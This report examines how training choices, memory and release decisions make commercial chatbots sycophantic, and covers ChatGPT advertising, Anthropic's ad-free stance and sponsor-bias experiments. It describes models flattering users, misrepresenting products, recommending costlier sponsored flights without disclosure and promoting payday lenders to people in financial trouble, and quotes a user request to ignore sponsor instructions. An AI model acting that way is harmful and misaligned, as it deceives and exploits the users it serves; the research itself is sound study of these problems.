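Other personal information can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question designed to invite agreement. Unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. A company that adds a memory feature can therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic without retraining the model.

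### Friendly examples and supportive judges

Supervised fine-tuning can teach sycophancy even when the examples contain no obvious flattery. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies. According to their 2025 preprint, the dataset had 3,667 pairs of messages and the training involved no feedback or preference optimisation.

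The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models still mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models made about as many mistakes as the original models or fewer, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra mistakes. The researchers suggest that warmth and not contradicting people go together in human writing, and that a model learns both when it learns one. If so, a company that asks its writers only for friendliness could get a chatbot that agrees with a sad user's false beliefs.

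A company can make a similar mistake when it uses an AI model in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

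For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one small Llama model with instructions that favoured the value and another with instructions that favoured its opposite. On average, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time and the second group 36.9 per cent. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9 per cent. The difference between the two groups was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The effects are modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Twenty random values showed no consistent pattern. But the average gap was still widening when training stopped, from 1.7 points halfway through to 3 points at the end.

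### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a more openly commercial goal. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, using the winning versions as example answers. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

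| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
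| | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, a model described a watch case as silicone although it had no information about the material. Harm increased in most cases even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama's social media posts were the exception, becoming more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou's abstract gives more dramatic figures, including a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, which the table shows as a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with the harms from a differently trained Qwen model, so the table is a better guide to what any one model gained and lost.

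Qwen's sales pitches became less honest without winning many more customers. Training to please an audience may therefore not explain the whole increase in dishonesty, and a comparison with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate the causes. The simulated customers seem to have been a reasonable guide to real ones. In El and Zou's test with human participants, people comparing product descriptions chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent.

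### Flattery and the intention to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often prefer flattering advice, which makes these experiments more commercially relevant. The researchers first compared 11 leading models with people who had answered the same requests for advice, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often. The models also sided with 51 per cent of Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong.

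In the most realistic of three experiments in a 2025 preprint, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. A random half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do. On seven-point scales, they ended up about one point more convinced that they were right than the other half, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

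In a second experiment, a machine-like tone did not weaken the effect of flattery on people's judgement. In a third, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken it either. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to fix the fault because flattery keeps people coming back, and that training on users' positive ratings can carry it into the next model.

The experiment measured intentions after one conversation, and those intentions may not last. When Kirk and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for a month, the appeal of a friendlier model faded considerably. A company that measured how flattery affected cancellations after six months might find it less profitable than a short test would suggest.

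Tact could also provide some of the same appeal. Isley and colleagues asked 200 people to compare ordinary criticism with a more considerate version. When the comments came from humans, participants rated the considerate version 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to seek advice from its author. For comments by language models, which are usually polite already, the difference was only 0.13 points. Both versions told the advice-seeker they were wrong, so the study can't show how many people would choose tactful criticism over agreement.

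### Engagement without an engagement metric

Chai trained a reward model to predict whether users would keep talking, but a company can make a model engaging without such a reward model. It can train the model on warm example answers or tell raters to reward supportiveness. It can also train several versions for other reasons and release the one that brings test users back most often, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

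Repeated choices of this kind can add up. Suppose flattery and return visits each follow a bell curve across candidate versions, with a correlation of r. If the company releases the version with the most return visits out of k candidates, its expected level of flattery is

r × m

standard deviations above the average candidate, where m is the expected score of the best of k random draws. For four candidates, m is about 1.03. If r is 0.3, one choice adds about 0.3 standard deviations of flattery, which is easy to miss. If every new set of candidates starts from the previous winner, ten choices add about three standard deviations, although no engineer has ever rewarded flattery.

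The result is the same whether the company wants return visits to increase subscription renewals or to show more advertisements. A test that blocks overly sycophantic versions of the model would interrupt the process in either case.

Yang and colleagues argue that blaming preference training makes sycophancy look like the fault of users, when developers choose the data. They are right that developers are responsible, but that responsibility doesn't depend on which training stage matters most. Developers also choose the raters, write their guidelines and decide whether a thumbs-up should count.

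### Where a company chooses the signal

| Choice | How it can increase flattery | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The model learns from writing in which people give way to one another | The dataset and the model before fine-tuning, if published |
| Example answers | Warm examples can also teach deference | A sample of the examples and the instructions to their writers |
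| Human raters | Some groups reward agreement with false claims | The guidelines, and whether independent raters make the same choices |
| AI judges | Instructions can define support as agreement | The instructions, and the scores they give to honest and flattering answers |
| User feedback | A few people reward answers that harm them | Which behaviour the company uses and how much weight it gets |
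| System prompt and memory | Instructions or personal details can discourage criticism | Replies to the same question with and without them |
| Release decision | The company selects the version people return to | The measures staff used, and whether a sycophancy test can block release |

A public promise not to maximise time spent, such as OpenAI's, covers only part of the user feedback and release decision rows in the table. A company could keep that promise and still train its model on supportive examples.

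Anyone with access to a chatbot can repeat Li and colleagues' test by describing the same behaviour once as their own and once as somebody else's. They can also switch memory off, or compare a model before and after an update. These checks can reveal flattery but not its cause. Yang and colleagues could study the causes only because the developers of the three models they examined had released intermediate versions and most of the training data, which the largest AI companies don't do.

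Even an auditor with full access could miss manipulation aimed at a small group of users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger harmful replies. An auditor of a commercial chatbot could start with highly rated conversations in which users seemed distressed or unusually dependent on the model, and check whether the model's advice was good.

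## Advertising in ChatGPT and the ad-free alternative

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. A month later, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, ad-free. Both companies already sold subscriptions, so they disagreed mostly about how advertising would change an assistant over time.

### From a test to a billion dollars a year

OpenAI published its principles before it showed any advertisements. It undertook to keep answers independent of advertising, to keep conversations private from advertisers and to give users control over what they saw. It also repeated its August 2025 promise not to optimise for time spent. The company wrote that "we prioritise user trust and user experience over revenue", according to The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*

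OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), subscribers to more expensive plans would see no advertisements, and free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the company said it would always offer an ad-free plan but did not rule out advertisements on other paid plans.

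At first advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit about $200,000, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost*. In the spring OpenAI also began charging by the click, with a suggested opening bid of $3 to $5. An analyst said in Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT* that OpenAI needed to keep up demand and win advertisers' trust, and that the price per thousand views was already falling. In May OpenAI opened a self-service system that small businesses could use.

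By the end of August, advertising was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Most campaigns by then paid for clicks or aimed at later outcomes such as purchases. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so advertising revenue was less than $1 a year per user, although many users had ad-free plans or lived in countries where ChatGPT did not show ads. OpenAI's total revenue had passed an annual rate of $20 billion in 2025, so advertising was still a small part of it. The company has reportedly told investors to expect $100 billion within four years, a figure that AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes* compares with Meta's advertising revenue.

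### Choosing an advertisement and keeping it out of the answer

OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, where a user's settings allow, to past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. Someone planning meals might see an advertisement for a grocery delivery service. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement but do not see the conversations. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that, by October, a custom language model was working out what a user wanted from several messages, running the auction among advertisers and placing the winning advertisement.

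Advertisements in ChatGPT are labelled and appear outside the answer, and OpenAI says that they have no influence on what ChatGPT writes. Users can see the label, but they cannot check the claim about influence. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that nobody without access to the training process can tell whether a company has adjusted its chatbot's answers to favour a product.

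A company could also keep its promise to exclude advertisements from answers while training its model to prolong conversations, so that people spend more time beside the advertisements. OpenAI's February announcement goes through the advertising principles in turn but doesn't mention time spent in ChatGPT. Under "long-term value", it discusses how advertisements can help people find products.

In June, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told an advertising festival that the company was leaving "the attention economy" and wanted to judge its advertising by whether it helped people get things done. According to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI also says that showing advertisements has not measurably changed how people use the app. That would fit the Facebook experiments, in which removing advertisements changed people's use only modestly. It does not settle whether dependence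 on advertising will change what OpenAI builds.

OpenAI changed its rules for ChatGPT advertisers four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). In February, it had said it would not place advertisements near conversations about health. Accepting a health company as an advertiser doesn't necessarily break that rule, because the company's advertisement could appear beside a conversation about something else.

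When the test began, the technology writer John Battelle noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new advertising formats and ways of buying ads. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he called this a "wide open hole" in the company's pledges. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. Native ads resemble the content around them, so they could make the separation between ads and answers harder to notice, even if every ad kept its label.

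### Who sees the advertisements

In August, the researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published an outside audit of advertising in ChatGPT, described in Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They set up 91 accounts that imitated people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. In more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, mostly for consumer goods. The advertisements were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised.

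Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements, whatever their race. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000 this compounds to

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the odds for the richer account would be a little over a third of those for the poorer one. The published ratio is rounded, and small differences in it matter when compounded fifty times, so this is only a rough guide.

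The researchers could not tell why the gap arose. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the accounts' conversations may have differed in ways that attracted more advertisements. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but had too few accounts to rule one out. In an article for Brookings, an American think tank, three of the researchers discuss who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

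If the pattern holds for real users, the people least able to pay for an ad-free plan would also see more advertisements than others on the same plan. The audit measured exposure to advertisements, so it can't show whether anyone bought something they regretted or used ChatGPT for longer.

### Anthropic's case for staying ad-free

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic argues that people reveal more in an open-ended conversation than in a search box, which makes the conversation useful but also makes them easier to influence. An appreciable share of conversations with Claude are about sensitive or deeply personal matters, and Anthropic thinks ads would often be inappropriate there.

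Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom. One with advertising would also consider whether the conversation offered a chance to sell something. Helping the user and selling to them might often lead to the same advice, but the user could not easily tell when they didn't.

Anthropic also objects to advertisements that appear separately from the answer and don't change it, because they would still give a company a reason to increase how long and how often people use the assistant, even though "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". Anthropic adds that developers do not fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so the effects of an advertising incentive would be hard to predict. It also expects such incentives to grow once a company has built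 them into its revenue targets.

OpenAI says it doesn't do what the sleep example describes, but the argument about engagement does apply to the advertisements it shows. The changing rules and the interest in native formats give some support to the prediction that incentives will grow, though the audit found the original separation still in place.

Anthropic accepts that opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It promises to explain why if it ever needs to revisit its decision against advertising. It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users who ask, provided the user initiates them and not an advertiser. The refusal to carry ads was also useful marketing. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement that appeared to mock OpenAI's plans.

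Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began. In a *New York Times* essay that February, she wrote that she did not consider advertising wrong in itself, but worried about the record of medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs that people had given ChatGPT, partly because they thought it had no other agenda. She warned that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles, but thought the revenue would later give the company strong reasons to override them, and compared this with how Facebook had abandoned its early promises on privacy.

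### People who will not pay, and companies that want to grow

The usual reply to Anthropic is that most people use chatbots without paying. In October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and a reported 35 million subscribers to its Plus and Pro plans, or about 4 per cent. In MediaPost's *Simo how OpenAI ads adult mode will work*, Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who oversaw its advertising plans, defends advertising as a way to offer more intelligence to people who do not pay. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most consumers in a survey panel would accept advertisements in return for free access but disliked any blurring of information and promotion.

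The reply has some merit, because in the economic model by Ji and colleagues, advertising helps pay for better answers, so a complete ban can leave some people with a worse service. Anthropic keeps a free version of Claude, gives non-profits a discount and may introduce cheaper plans, but its paying customers have to cover the cost. Hitzig suggested making such a subsidy explicit by having businesses that use AI for valuable work pay a surcharge towards everyone else's access. She also proposed independent oversight with real power over how companies use conversations for advertising, and trusts or cooperatives that would control people's data on their behalf.

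Free access is a weaker justification for advertising to children, who have less money to spend and may be easier to persuade. OpenAI does not show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Ji and colleagues note that Senator Edward Markey has introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors in the United States.

A second reply is that an ad-free company also wants people to come back. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o that had done well on daily return visits. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, and it also gains when free users come to rely on Claude and upgrade. Its claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is therefore too strong. The claim is more plausible for business customers, since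 an employer paying for an assistant generally wants its staff to finish their work.

### What an extra message is worth

A chatbot company has to pay for computing power for every reply, whereas an extra hour of streaming costs Netflix little. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites an estimate that OpenAI's computing cost more than $9 billion in 2025. Because of these costs, the customers who use a chatbot most can be the least profitable.

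Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month, each message costs the company 2 cents to answer, and people who use it more are less likely to cancel. If someone sends m messages a month and has a chance c of cancelling each month, the company can expect a total profit of

(20 − 0.02m) / c

dollars. All the numbers here are hypothetical, and real costs vary greatly between a short reply and a long research task.

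| Messages a month | Chance of cancelling each month | Profit each month | Average stay | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | $19 | 5 months | $95 |
| 200 | 10% | $16 | 10 months | $160 |
| 500 | 5% | $10 | 20 months | $200 |
| 800 | 4% | $4 | 25 months | $100 |
| 1,200 | 4% | −$4 | 25 months | −$100 |

The company profits most from the user who sends 500 messages. It wants light users, who are likely to cancel, to find more reasons to return, and it wants the heaviest users to send fewer messages. A model that made everyone's conversations longer would help the company in the first two rows and hurt it in the others. In the last row, the company loses another $4 for every month the customer stays.

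Other ways of charging change how the company would feel about someone whose use grew from 500 messages a month to 1,200.

| How the assistant earns money | Change in monthly profit from the extra 700 messages |
|---|---|
| $20 fee, no limit | −$14 |
| $20 fee, limit of 500 messages | None, because the limit prevents them |
| $20 fee up to 500 messages, $100 plan above that | +$66 |
| 3 cents a message | +$7 |
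| Free, with advertisements earning 0.75 cents a message | −$8.75 |
| The same, if a message costs only 0.5 cents to answer | +$1.75 |

A usage limit stops the company from losing money on heavy users, at the risk of annoying them. But once the company sells a more expensive plan for use above the limit, it gains a great deal from users who come to depend on the assistant enough to need that plan. OpenAI has charged $20 a month for Plus and $200 for Pro (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*). In this example, selling upgrades creates a much stronger incentive to increase use than advertising does.

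A company that charges per message earns more from each additional one, however many a person already sends. But the customer sees the bill grow and has a reason to stop when extra messages no longer help, a warning that users of an ad-funded service don't get.

The advertising figure in the table comes from real prices. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that advertisements appeared with about 13 per cent of the more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses that a marketing company examined. At the opening price of 6 cents a view, one advertisement in every eight replies brings in 0.75 cents a message. That is less than the assumed 2 cents it costs to answer, so OpenAI would still lose money on a free user who sends many messages, though less than it would without advertisements. Its offer to remove advertisements for free users who accept fewer messages makes sense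 on this arithmetic. If computing became cheap enough, each message would earn a profit and OpenAI, like Facebook, would have a reason to want as many as possible.

Charging by the click changes the incentive again. A ten-message conversation about mattresses that ends in a $3 click earns OpenAI $2.80 after the cost of answering, while a hundred messages about a divorce cost it $2 and may earn nothing. Most ChatGPT campaigns now pay for clicks or aim at outcomes, so OpenAI has less reason to value length itself and more reason to value conversations that lead to a purchase. If OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of the answers ever weakened, Anthropic's sleep example would matter more than it did when advertisers paid only for views.

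### Models told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to users when a company wants them to promote sponsors. The researchers gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant on a travel website that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. A user then asked for help choosing a flight, and the model could offer a cheaper one or a sponsored one at almost twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline could not explain the result.

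Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. These rates date from around the end of 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 per cent to those who seemed poor. To find out what drove such differences, Wu and colleagues told the models the user's wealth, w, and the website's commission rate, r. If the sponsored flight costs s and the other one n, they modelled the chance that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

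1 / (1 + e^−(α + β(n − s)/w + γrs)).

Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth, and γ is the weight it gives to the commission. Most models favoured the sponsor and took some account of what the user could afford, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They were apparently following an instruction to help sponsors more than calculating what the website would earn.

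In another test, the user asked the assistant to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average and left out the price 21 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem.

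The worst results came from a test in which a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, while every other model tested did so at least 60 per cent of the time. Claude's refusals show that a model can follow commercial instructions in general and still decline a harmful one.

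Telling a website's assistant to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations for many models, though often not to zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after such an instruction, sometimes more than 90 per cent of the time. A company would therefore have to test each model before relying on the instruction.

### A short request from the user

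*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. The paper also confirmed that a user's wealth matters. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent hardly changed it.

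The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| The user's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

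The paper's title credits the table, but the request that included a table also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. The same instruction without a table worked almost as well for the open models. Maier and colleagues did not test a table alone, so the clear instruction about price may matter most. Such an instruction is easy to give for two similar flights but much harder for a mattress or an insurance policy, where the cheapest choice may be a bad one.

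The measured size of the original bias also depends on which language model classifies the replies. Three language models classified the same replies from the open models, and their figures for the share of sponsored recommendations were 47, 65 and 71 per cent. The effect of the four requests was nearly the same under all three, which makes it the more reliable finding.

Maier and colleagues tested the requests only on the flight task. In their version of the payday loan test, both OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender or loan in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 96 per cent. The researchers counted key words, so a reply that warned against payday loans would also count, but they found few such cases when they read 30 replies. Someone who urgently needs money is unlikely to think to ask for a neutral comparison, so a remedy that depends on the user asking would probably fail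 where it is most needed.

These experiments used simulated customers and a design that OpenAI says it avoids, in which the sponsor's interest is written into the assistant's instructions. They are more directly relevant to assistants on travel and shopping sites, and to what could happen if a chatbot company changed its policy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 real participants. Many more people selected randomly chosen ebooks when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had ordinary placement in search results. But when participants could exchange their book for $1, the researchers found no significant sign that the chatbot's customers valued their books less.

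### Comparing how assistants hold attention

Biased advice is a different harm from compulsive use. A booking assistant can cost someone $700 in two minutes, and the sponsor gains nothing from a longer conversation. None of these experiments measured whether a model tried to prolong a conversation or bring the user back, so they can't test Anthropic's argument that advertising encourages a company to maximise engagement.

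Rosendo-Rios and Shukla studied advertising and engagement together in four experiments with 1,063 people, but they varied the plans on offer rather than the assistant's behaviour. Adding one plan with advertisements led free users to move up to it and paying subscribers to move down to it. Offering two such plans kept more of the subscribers. They also found that longer advertisements led to higher engagement than shorter ones, but they defined engagement as a person's immediate response to a task, which is weak evidence about use over weeks or months.

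The closest existing comparison is De Freitas and colleagues' test of how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The test covered too few apps, and their characters differed too much, for the results to answer the question for general assistants.

Comparing ChatGPT's plans with and without advertisements would not reveal whether advertising has influenced how OpenAI trains its models if both kinds of plan use the same ones. Researchers could instead put the same conversations to successive versions of ChatGPT and Claude from before and after February 2026. They could count how often each model ends a finished task with another question, flatters the user or responds to a goodbye by raising a new subject. If these behaviours became more common in ChatGPT but not in Claude, that would be evidence for Anthropic's argument, though both companies change their models often and for many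 other reasons.
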